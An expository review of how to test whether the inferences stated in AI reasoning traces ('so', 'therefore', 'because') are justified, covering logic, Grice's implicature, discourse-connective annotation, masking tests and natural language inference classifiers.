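# Testing whether the inferences stated in long AI-generated reasoning are justified by their content

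## What it means for a stated inference to be justified

Given a hard question, a current language model usually writes out some working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Traces contain many words like "so", "therefore" and "because", which indicate that one claim supports another, but a model can write these words even when that support is missing. Testing a stated inference means checking, from the content of the claims, whether one supports the other.

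*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the query (the question plus any documents supplied with it), the trace and the answer. Evaluators usually split the trace into steps, often at the end of each sentence or at blank lines. Traces used to have few steps. Those collected in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) averaged 3.4 steps, while *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes traces of tens to hundreds of steps that depend on one another.

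The growth came with reasoning models, also called thinking models, which developers train to write at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional training for mathematics as rewarding the model when its final answer matches the known one. That reward does not depend on whether one step follows from another. Thinking models also correct themselves more often. In a comparison of small open models, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models and 3–15% of responses from the others.

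Here is an invented trace, much shorter than a real one. The question is whether a visitor who takes the afternoon bus can see all of a small-town museum.

1. The museum closes at 17:00, and last entry is an hour before closing.
2. So last entry is at 16:00.
3. The bus reaches the museum at 15:45.
4. So the visitor will have time to see the whole collection.

The "so" in step 2 is justified because an hour before 17:00 is 16:00. The "so" in step 4 is not justified, because although the visitor gets in and has 75 minutes, the trace includes no information about the size of the collection.

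### Validity, soundness and licensed links

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and a premise is a claim offered in support of another claim, the conclusion. A connective is a word, such as "so", that joins premises to a conclusion. The link is the relation of support that the trace states or implies between them.

Logicians have an exact standard for one kind of support, called validity. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) define validity by the absence of counterexamples, which are interpretations that make every premise true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can have false premises, but it is sound only if all its premises are true.

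AI researchers use these words more loosely. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, so its definition of validity includes correctness. Lee and Hockenmaier found that work on factual questions tends to define validity as entailment, while work on mathematics and logic tends to define it as correctness. Comparing two published "validity" scores therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

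Entailment is also too strict a standard for most professional reasoning. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray may have reasoned well even though other explanations remain possible. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore drops strict entailment and instead requires each inference to be clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point.

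A broader definition covers both the doctor and the logician. An inference is justified when its premises, together with acceptable background knowledge, give the conclusion the kind and strength of support that the connective asserts. How strong that support must be depends on the wording. If step 4 had read "so the visitor may have time to see the whole collection", the same premises would have been enough.

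Acceptable background is harder to define. Step 2 needs subtraction, and nobody would ask a model to write out the rules for it. Step 4 needs an unstated premise about one particular museum, something like "the collection takes less than 75 minutes to see". In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that take several inferences to answer, annotators could use general knowledge to understand the text, but not to supply facts that the evidence did not support. Without such a limit, every true conclusion would follow from the background alone, whatever the stated premises were. The problem is worst in mathematics, because every theorem already follows from the axioms. An annotator who allowed all of mathematics as background would have to accept any inference that ended in a theorem.

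### Four questions about one inference

People who discuss a model's reasoning often run together four questions:

- Is the conclusion true?
- Are the premises true?
- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
- Did the model rely on this link to reach its answer?

Two invented lines pull the answers apart:

- Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the capital of Australia is on the coast.
- Canberra has a parliament building, so Canberra is the capital of Australia.

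In the Sydney line, the premise and the conclusion are both false (Canberra is inland), but the conclusion follows from the premise, given the common knowledge that Sydney is a coastal city. In the Canberra line, both are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, because Sydney also has a parliament building, for the state of New South Wales, and isn't the capital.

Jacovi and colleagues labeled factual support and logic separately. In one task, annotators checked facts against Wikipedia passages. In another, they judged the logic while assuming that every stated fact was right. In their example, a trace gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The Texas figure and the conclusion are wrong, but the step counts as logically correct. Across the main dataset, 77.3% of traces had at least one step that the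 passages did not fully support, and 18.5% had a logical error. When the researchers examined 40 unsupported steps by hand, only 19 were untrue, so the 77.3% figure does not measure how many traces contained a false step. The models are also old. Still, unsupported steps affected far more traces than logical errors did, and a single score per trace would have hidden that difference.

Many definitions merge these questions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which concerns models that score solutions, counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. That may be sensible for training a scorer, but it gives the same label to the Sydney line, which needs a corrected fact, and to steps like the Canberra line, which need a better reason.

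Neither line shows whether a model relied on the link. A model that writes the Canberra line was probably trained on text that names Australia's capital many thousands of times, and it may not have used the parliament building to reach its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a coherent rationale cannot be assumed to describe how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "faithful" for a trace that does reflect what the model relied on. (Lee and Hockenmaier note that other authors use "faithful" for text that is consistent with the query and the earlier steps, which is a different property.) Finding out what a model relied on takes experiments on the model, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, because even a careful reading of the trace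 cannot show it.

### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

A valid inference cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. So if a reasoning trace leads to a wrong answer, it must contain a false premise or an inference whose premises don't entail its conclusion. A right answer doesn't rule out these errors, because valid reasoning from false premises can reach a true conclusion, and an unjustified inference can reach one by luck.

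A model can reach a correct answer through unjustified steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) describes a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. Advani points to the wrong multiplier, but the multiplication is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. The two errors cancel, so the answer is correct. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It showed instead that Anne is big, but still returned the right verdict.

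Stronger models do this too, though apparently not often. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on very hard physics questions. One question was partly about whether a mute on the bridge of a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass, not because of the amplitude. In a second trace, the model had to count how many values in a spectrum lie below 14, and it treated two of them as exactly equal. They are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

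Of the 237 traces, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24, about one in six of those with a right answer, had a right answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. In 22 of the 24, the error was in a side remark, in a branch that the model abandoned or repaired, or in a calculation whose exact result did not matter. Only the violin trace and the counting trace lacked a valid argument for their answer. This is fairly reassuring, with one large reservation. Yeadon and colleagues defined an error as a false claim, and did not mark a plausible claim as an error merely because its support was missing. A trace made up entirely of true statements joined by unjustified inferences could therefore be counted as error-free.

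Other counts are much worse. Advani found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters). Judge models scored the steps, and reasoning counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8 out of 1. When Advani sorted flawed steps by hand, 60.3% of those from unassisted runs were calculation errors and only 14.3% were invalid inferences. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of older models on olympiad mathematics. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for o1 and never for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues examined 1,920 newer traces on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A panel of models flagged at least one defect, rated minor or worse, in 877 of them (about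 46%), but that count includes traces with wrong answers.

These figures come from different models, questions of different difficulty and different definitions of a flaw, so they cannot be combined into one rate. None of them measures the rate of unlicensed links.

Whether it matters that the stated inferences are justified depends on what the reader wants from the trace. Someone who needs only the answer, from a system with a good record on similar questions, can often ignore the inferences, but a physician usually can't. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that an explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the rationale for a suggested diagnosis. That is useful only if the stated reasons bear on the diagnosis. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy,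 but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. A doctor who used those traces to catch the wrong diagnoses, or to choose a treatment, would often have relied on reasoning that contained clinical errors.

In law, much of an argument's value to the reader lies in how it gets from the facts to the result. *LEGO* (2026) catalogued errors by language models, many of them gaps that an opposing lawyer would look for. The largest group (158, or 36.74%) concerned the choice of legal provision, which the facts of the case have to justify. Another 89 (20.70%) violated a rule's prerequisites, and 30 bypassed an exception.

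Shao and colleagues point out that open research problems have no known solutions to compare a conclusion against. Unless an experiment can test the conclusion independently, a reader can check only the premises and the links from them to the conclusion.

### The parts of a test

To test a stated inference, a person or program must find the inference and its premises, decide how strongly the premises must support the conclusion, and judge whether they do.

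The inferences in the museum trace are easy to find because "so" marks both of them. Finding their premises takes some care. Step 4 depends on the closing time in step 1, the last entry in step 2 and the bus in step 3, so a tester who looked only at the line directly above would miss the first two. In a trace of several hundred steps, the premise may be pages back. How much support an inference needs depends on its wording and its field, since "will have time" needs stronger support than "may have time", and a proof needs stronger support than a diagnosis.

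People still disagree about whether a step is justified. Jacovi and colleagues had five annotators label each step, and their agreement on the logical steps was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then examined the 52 logical steps with the worst disagreement, allowing more than one cause for each. Calculations or units contributed to 42.31% of them, unclear references to 30.77% and world knowledge to 15.38%. The last two causes aren't really disagreements about logic, because an unclear reference leaves the premises uncertain and a dispute over world knowledge is often about what counts as background. Two people could disagree about step 4 of the museum trace just because only one of them assumed that a small-town museum fills two rooms.

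## What words such as "therefore" and "because" assert

The word "so" in a reasoning trace can introduce the conclusion of a proof, an effect, a guess based on evidence, or just the next topic. Each use can be wrong in a different way, so a tester has to determine which one is meant before judging whether it is justified.

### Grice on "therefore"

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, discussed the sentence "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". Someone who utters it says that the man is English and that he is brave. The meaning of "therefore" also commits the speaker to the claim that he is brave because he is English, but Grice did not count that commitment as part of what the speaker says. He did not want to call the utterance strictly false if the man is English and brave but his bravery does not follow from his being English.

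Grice used the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Many implicatures depend on the situation. In another of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on at a bank and hears that he hasn't been to prison yet. The listener has to work out the insinuation from what they know about the friend and the job. The implicature of "therefore" doesn't have to be worked out this way. Grice called this kind of implicature conventional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is part of the meaning of the sentence used. So a reader can judge a trace by the ordinary meaning of "therefore" without deciding whether a language model intends anything by it.

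If "so" works like "therefore", then on Grice's account the example from the previous section, "Canberra has a parliament building, so Canberra is the capital of Australia", contains no false statement. A fact-checker who checks the two claims separately will pass it. The line is still faulty because a reader who trusts it will believe that the parliament building establishes the conclusion, and may apply the same reasoning to Sydney and wrongly conclude that Sydney is the capital.

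Grice offers no argument for his judgment about strict falsity, and someone could reasonably insist that the Canberra line is false. A tester doesn't need to settle this, because both sides accept that the word carries a commitment, and the tester is checking that commitment. The link counts as a separate item, so a line with two claims and one "therefore" needs three checks.

"Because", by contrast, often makes the causal relation part of what the speaker says, as in "The pipe burst because the water froze." Someone can agree that the water froze and the pipe burst but still deny the sentence: "It didn't burst because the water froze; it burst because a digger hit it." The violin trace that Yeadon and colleagues found uses "because" in this way, so a fact-checker who reads the whole sentence can mark it as false even though the frequency does go down.

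### Causes, reasons for belief and reasons for speaking

Some uses of "because" introduce evidence for a claim rather than its cause. Schnieder (2010) imagines two friends walking past an apartment, one of whom says, "The Shermans are at home, because their lights are on". The speaker is inferring from the lights that the Shermans are home. Schnieder calls this use evidential or inferential, in contrast to the explanatory use.

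In 1990, the linguist Eve Sweetser distinguished three uses of connectives such as "because". A connective can relate an event or state in the world to its cause. It can also relate a belief to the speaker's reason for holding it, or give the reason for a speech act, such as a question or an order. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether these are different meanings of "because" or one meaning applied to different things, but on either view the three uses have to be checked differently.

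Compare two sentences about a house:

- They have left, so the lights are off.
- The lights are off, so they have left.

The first is naturally read as a causal claim that the residents switched off the lights as they went out. Checking it means finding out what turned the lights off. The second gives a reason to believe that the house is empty, and checking it means asking how well a dark house indicates an empty one.

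Either the causal sentence or the inference can be sound without the other. Suppose the residents have switched off the lights and gone out for the evening, but on other nights they are in bed by this hour. The causal sentence is correct, but the inference is weak because the house would also be dark if they were asleep. Now suppose they leave at eight every morning, when a timer switches off the lights. The causal sentence is wrong because the timer turned off the lights, but a neighbor who knows the routine and sees the lights go off has good evidence that the residents have left.

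The wording alone does not determine what either sentence means. Someone who saw the family drive away but can't see the house might use the first sentence as a prediction about the lights. In an office with a power cut, the second sentence could state a cause.

A small change to these sentences produces an example of Sweetser's third use: "Have they left? Because the lights are off." A question is neither true nor false, so there is no conclusion to check, only whether the lights being off is a good reason to ask. Traces contain similar sentences, such as "Let me redo the calculation, because the units don't match". The units may in fact match, or the mismatch may be a poor reason to redo the calculation, but the sentence doesn't draw a conclusion about the problem.

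In mathematics, nearly every "so" links a belief to the reason for it. Nothing causes *x* to be 4 in "3*x* = 12, so *x* = 4". Medical traces also use "so" to link a cause to its effect, as in "she has an infection, so she has a fever". "She has a fever, so she has an infection" infers the cause from the effect. Only this second inference needs a check for other causes of fever.

### Sense labels and logical operators

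Linguists have labeled these differences on a large scale in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators marked connectives and gave each a sense. The four broad classes of sense are contingency (causes and conditions), comparison, expansion and time. Contingency includes a sense called Cause, with subtypes for whether the connective introduces the reason or the result. Version 3 also has a separate sense, Cause+Belief, for evidence offered in support of a belief, and others marked SpeechAct for Sweetser's third use. The labels record which relation the text expresses, not whether that relation holds, so an annotator could correctly label the Canberra line as Cause+Belief.

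*MetaLogic* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses connectives to help translate text into logic. Its annotators worked on 1,000 passages from questions in the GMAT and LSAT, which are used for admission to business and law schools. They marked which statements support or rebut which others, and wrote formulas for the logical structure inside statements. They had reference tables that matched each connective to its treebank senses and to one logical operator, but could depart from the tables where their understanding of the text required it.

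Here is how the two schemes would treat five sentences about the house:

| Sentence | Treebank sense | Operator in MetaLogic |
|---|---|---|
| They have left, so the lights are off. | Cause | left → off |
| The lights are off, so they have left. | Cause+Belief | off → left |
| If they have left, the lights are off. | Condition | left → off |
| The lights went off after they left. | Time (succession) | left → off |
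| They have left, but the lights are on. | Concession | left ∧ on |

Three sentences with different meanings have the same formula. The "if" sentence does not claim that anyone has left, and the "after" sentence gives only an order of events. The first two sentences have different formulas, but these differ only in the direction of the arrow and do not show that one sentence states a cause and the other cites evidence. "But" becomes plain "and" (∧), which drops the suggestion that one would have expected the lights to be off.

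The arrow has a worse problem for anyone testing inferences. In standard propositional logic, A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever both claims are true, whatever they are about. "Canberra has a parliament building → Canberra is the capital" is therefore true, as is every other unjustified inference between two truths. A test for whether the arrow holds would miss the failure that Grice's example illustrates.

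In addition to the arrow, Huang and colleagues use a separate layer to record which statements support or rebut others. Their logic also has an operator for necessity, which could turn "A → B" into the stronger "necessarily, if A then B". Their software added that operator for words such as "must" and "clearly", but not for an ordinary "so". The support and rebuttal relations were not easy to annotate either. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.43 for these relations and 0.57 for the operators inside statements.

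### The masking test

If two clauses are related, a reader should often be able to guess the connective between them without seeing it. In a masking test, researchers blank out the connective, ask people or a model which one belongs there, and compare the answer with the original.

In *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, Ko and Li (2020) used this test on sentences written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They collected about 1,200 sentences from a version of GPT-2 trained further on casual dialogue, and about 1,200 from the original model, which continued human-written lines cut off just after the connective. Five crowd workers saw each sentence with the connective removed and chose between four groups of connectives, one of which contained "because", "therefore", "if", "so" and "since", or answered that no relation held.

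At least three of the five workers agreed on a relation in 89.7% of sentences from the dialogue-trained model and 83.5% of those from the original one. In those sentences, GPT-2's connective matched the majority's choice 81.5% of the time for the dialogue-trained model and 74.9% for the original. The match rate was above 92% for both models when all five workers agreed, and fell to 64.3% and 53.2%, respectively, when only three did.

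Inference words did worse than average. When the original GPT-2 model used a word from the group containing "because" and "so", the majority of readers chose that group for only 75 of 121 sentences. In 29 of the other 46, readers thought "and" fitted best, so they saw an additional remark rather than a reason or condition. Ko and Li found that the most common kind of error was a connective signaling a relation that did not hold, as in "Jazz is good, because my favorite is country music".

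They also tried to repair the text by training a second model to predict the missing connective and substituting its prediction. Agreement for the original model's sentences rose from 74.9% to 80.4%. This makes the text read better, but it also shows a way to pass the test without better reasoning, since replacing an unjustified "because" with "and" removes the inference instead of supplying a better reason for it.

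*Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) tested whether eight language models could predict the connectives masked in 17,476 items from the Penn Discourse Treebank, given 66 single-word candidates. The best model ranked the original word first 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% for connectives that signal addition, such as "and", but 34% for those that introduce a result, such as "so" and "therefore". Several models seemed to default to "and" when uncertain.

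Pandia and colleagues then built 30 pairs of nearly identical short passages, each with a gap for a linking word. In one pair, a man needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. "Therefore" fits the gap if he then goes to the optician, and "however" fits if he goes to the shoe store. Random guessing would pick the right type of word for both passages in a pair about 25% of the time. Seven of the eight models scored 10% or less, because they tended to give the same answer for both passages, and the eighth scored 30%.

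Both studies are now dated, and today's models write connectives far more fluently. But a model can use connectives fluently while ignoring what they contribute, because if it knows the topic, it can often guess the relation from the clauses alone. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) therefore reversed the test by supplying the connective and using invented words for the things it connected. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. The same conclusion follows if "because I love" is replaced with "although I hate", but a reader must understand "although" to draw it.

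The researchers gave 8,880 such items, most of them with a yes-or-no question, to 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 scored at least five percentage points above chance. On words such as "although" and "even though", all 17 were at chance, including the one model trained on reasoning traces, which did best overall and scored above 75% on causal connectives. When the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, such as mangos and kale, scores rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Size had made no clear difference with invented words, which suggests that the larger models' advantage came mostly from knowing more about the things the real words name. The study did not include the much larger models that lead the field, so its results don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

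*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested GPT-5, a leading model of its time, on text in 12 languages. Asked to choose among 17 relations between two passages, GPT-5 was right 48% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt, and 38% with them. Another task was to supply a connective that the writer had left out, or report that none belonged there. GPT-5's best score on this task in English was 24%. Two people who tried 30 English examples of each task outscored every model on every task, but they scored lowest on supplying connectives. Often more than one connective would fit, so part of the low score reflects the task.

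When choosing relations, GPT-5 most often confused the two shown in the sentences about the house. In 222 cases it labeled a causal relation as an explanation, the label for reasons and justifications. Bu and colleagues conclude that the model could recognize a relation that "because" would express, but did not distinguish well between a cause and a reason for believing something. A tester who relied on GPT-5 to decide how to check a "because" would often have run the wrong check.

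### What a fitting connective establishes

Even a perfect score on the masking test would not show whether an inference is justified. With its connective masked, the last step of the museum trace from the previous section reads "The bus reaches the museum at 15:45, ___ the visitor will have time to see the whole collection." Most readers would fill the blank with "so", and most would choose the same word if the ending were "the visitor will not have time to see the whole collection". The two conclusions contradict each other, and the arrival time isn't enough to determine which is right.

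This happens because people who fill the gap are asked what relation the writer probably meant, so they look for two clauses on the same subject, in an order that makes one a plausible reason for the other. But an inference is justified only if the premises support the conclusion as strongly as the wording claims. The workers in the Ko and Li study couldn't indicate strength, because "if", "so" and "therefore" were a single option.

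A valid inference can also fail the masking test. In "The digits of this number add up to 18, ___ it is divisible by 9", "so" is valid, but a reader who never learned the rule might put "and". In a long trace, the premise may also lie outside the two clauses the reader sees. A failed test is therefore a reason to look at a link more closely, and the test will catch sentences like the one about jazz. Passing it shows that the connective marks the relation a reader would expect.

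### Words that organize the text

Many connectives in reasoning traces do not state that one claim supports another. Here is an invented example: "So the question is whether the visitor can see everything. Wait, last entry isn't the same as closing time. So the visitor can stay until 17:00." The first "so" opens the discussion by restating the task, "wait" marks a pause before the objection, and only the last "so" draws a conclusion. A rough test is to replace "so" with "it follows that", which makes sense in the last sentence but sounds odd in the first.

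DiscoTrack has a relation label called "organization" for passages that introduce or point to other parts of the text. GPT-5 often confused it with the labels for adding a point or a detail. Ko and Li avoided much of the problem by discarding any connective directly followed by punctuation, and any "so" directly followed by an adjective or adverb, as in "so heavy". They checked 133 of the remaining sentences by hand, and all had a real relation. The same filter would work less well on traces, because it would discard "So, *x* = 4" along with "So, let's begin". Programs that split traces at keywords like "wait" face a similar difficulty.

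Models have also found causal relations in sentences that contain none. In "She was so certain that the train had left", "so" expresses how certain she was, and the rest of the sentence gives what she was certain of. Nothing in it causes anything else. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) asked several models, now old, whether sentences of this type contained a causal relation, and every model was right less than 20% of the time. Llama 2 found a causal relation in more than 90% of the "so … that" sentences of every type.

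Searching for connectives also misses inferences that have none. In the exam passages that Huang and colleagues annotated, models found rebuttals more easily than support. The researchers attribute this to keywords such as "however", which most rebuttals could contain but most statements in a supporting relation lack. If "so" were deleted from the last step of the museum trace, a keyword search would miss the inference, but the trace would still give no reason to think that 75 minutes is enough.

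## Entailment and the models that classify it

After working out what a "so" asserts, a tester checks whether the claims before it support the claim after it. The most common automatic check is whether the premises entail the conclusion, but AI researchers usually use "entail" more loosely than logicians do.

### Strict entailment and what a reader would infer

In the strict sense used in logic, the premises of an argument entail its conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true, and the argument is then valid. Sometimes the logical words alone guarantee this. "All the guides are tired, and Ana is a guide" entails "Ana is tired", and the entailment would hold with any other adjective in place of "tired", a point that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* makes about a similar example. In other cases the entailment depends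 on the meanings of ordinary words. "The scarf is red all over" entails "The scarf is not green all over", but replacing "green" with "woolen" would break the entailment.

The looser standard dates from 2005, when Ido Dagan and colleagues set up a competition for programs that judge inferences between short texts. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) recounts their definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical person would infer from the text that the hypothesis is true. Researchers now usually call the task natural language inference, and most of its datasets use three labels. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) gives the conventional definitions, in which the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise.

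*Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) discusses a pair on which the two standards differ. The premise is that airlines saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that companies reported growing costs. Most readers would accept the hypothesis, but it does not strictly follow, because a company's costs can grow without the company reporting it.

A conclusion can also be strictly entailed but fail the looser standard. The printed digits of a well-made sudoku, together with the rules, strictly entail every missing digit, but a typical reader can't infer the bottom row by looking at the grid. A hard but valid step in a proof can fail the looser standard for the same reason.

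*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* calls the looser standard "entailment by democracy". This standard suits the study of everyday language, but it gives no basis for calling a popular inference wrong. It may be about right for testing a travel plan but much too lax for testing a proof. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), Zaenen and colleagues object to the word "entailment" and prefer "textual inference", because many of the examples depend on world knowledge or on implicatures of the kind Grice described.

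### How a classifier scores a link

An entailment classifier is a model that assigns one of the three labels to a premise and a hypothesis. Many were trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has more than 550,000 pairs. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three alternative captions, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses, already labeled.

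Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, such as BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They feed it the premise and the hypothesis as one text with a marker in between, and add a final layer that outputs a number *z* for each label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (e^z(entailment) + e^z(neutral) + e^z(contradiction))

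If the numbers are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the correct label is neutral, the training program computes a penalty of −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. The penalty would be zero if the model had given neutral a probability of 1. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to other pairs.

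To apply the classifier to the last step of the museum trace, a tester joins the premises into one text: "The museum closes at 17:00. Last entry is at 16:00. The bus reaches the museum at 15:45." The hypothesis is the conclusion without its "so": "The visitor will have time to see the whole collection." A good classifier should assign most of the probability to the neutral label.

The tester also needs a rule for turning the scores into a verdict. An entailment score of 0.67 passes if the rule is to take the most probable label, but fails if the threshold is 0.7. Jaulmes and Alam (2026) chose 0.7 in *LCoT-GV*, where they used a classifier to connect the steps of long traces into graphs. Raising the threshold rejects more bad links but also more good ones.

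Training on three labels doesn't teach a classifier to grade evidence, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that the premises make the conclusion 67% likely. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does treat such scores as graded, and averages them over premises that are themselves uncertain. In its illustration, a woman puts on running shoes and stretches at sunset, and a model might give 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. But under the definitions above, that conclusion is neutral, the same label given to a conclusion for which there is no evidence.

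The training examples also differ from the inferences in a reasoning trace. *Entailed Between the Lines* distinguishes between explicit entailments, which follow from synonyms, paraphrase or grammar, and implied ones, which also require something such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. Most existing datasets overrepresent explicit entailments, so classifiers trained on these datasets have learned mainly from restatements.

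### Correct labels without the premise

A classifier can do well on an entailment dataset without comparing the two texts. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier using only the hypotheses, without the premises. It chose the right label 69% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of ten datasets.

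The cause is how people write captions to order. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the original caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed caption is vaguer (there are at least three people on the dock), the neutral one adds a purpose (she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family), and the contradictory one contains "not". Workers repeated these patterns thousands of times, and the classifier learned them.

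The same problem returned when language models began writing the data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% when models had written them, compared with 72% when people had. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

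A classifier with this fault could pass or fail a step in a trace because of how the conclusion is worded. An easy test is to replace every premise with the same unrelated statement. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with 279 pairs about category theory, a branch of mathematics, using the theorem "Right adjoints preserve limits" as the premise. Four open models from 2024 answered "neutral" for 96% to 100% of the pairs, so they weren't guessing from the hypothesis. These were general language models given the task as a written instruction, so a small classifier trained on SNLI would still need the same check before being trusted.

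### Pairs that divide readers

The looser standard assumes that there is something a typical reader would infer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives a pair that tests this assumption. The premise is "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside", and the hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves". Of 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and 1 contradiction, depending on how they related electronics to technological advances. A dataset that keeps only the majority label would record the pair as entailment. On the strict standard, the 17 who chose neutral have a good case, since "generally" allows for exceptions and electronics might be one.

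Such splits persist even with more annotators. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected about 19,840 judgments using 50 annotators and confirmed that the disagreements were reproducible, according to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that about 20% of the pairs Pavlick and Kwiatkowski inspected had a substantial second opinion.

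The splits don't come mainly from unsure annotators either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs, all originally labeled neutral, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. All five agreed on only 105 pairs. Average confidence was 5.39 on those pairs and still 4.67 on pairs that split three to two. The researchers chose pairs whose labels might change when a photograph replaced the caption, so the rate of disagreement may not be typical.

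Current models do well against the majority label. In the same study, two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched it on more than 90% of the pairs. But most of the pairs were still neutral after relabeling, so a program that always answered "neutral" would also have scored well. Some of the errors larger models still make may be defensible answers. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 answers that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong on a popular dataset, and found some room for interpretation in every pair. Ambiguity doesn't explain every error, though, since none of the models in the paper, now two years old, exceeded 70% on ANLI, a dataset written to make models fail.

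Annotators also tend to label a hypothesis as entailed when it adds a little new content but otherwise follows, as *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) found. A classifier trained on those labels may pass a step that adds a small unsupported detail. This matters more for traces than for captions, because a small detail can be decisive in a proof or a contract.

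A split among annotators can help a tester by signaling that the link depends on how an ambiguity in the trace is read. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for identifying that ambiguity instead of only recording the votes. For the electronics pair, this would mean asking an answerable question: does "generally" cover electronics?

### Mathematical text

Mathematics ought to be easier, since its terms have exact definitions. De Paiva and colleagues tested this with 31 sentences from abstracts in a category theory journal. Three team members each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for every sentence, giving 279 pairs. They tried to treat the technical terms as blackboxes, so a careful reader would need little mathematics. Ten models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 71% (Llama 2) and 91% (Claude 3).

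Most of them did worst on neutral pairs. Llama 3 got 95% of the entailments right but only 48% of the neutral pairs, and even Claude 3 got only 85% of the neutral pairs right. This weakness matters for testing reasoning because the premises of an unjustified step usually neither establish nor rule out its conclusion. The most important error for a tester is therefore classifying a neutral pair as an entailment. The five models that the team tried first made this error on 6.5% to 30.1% of neutral pairs.

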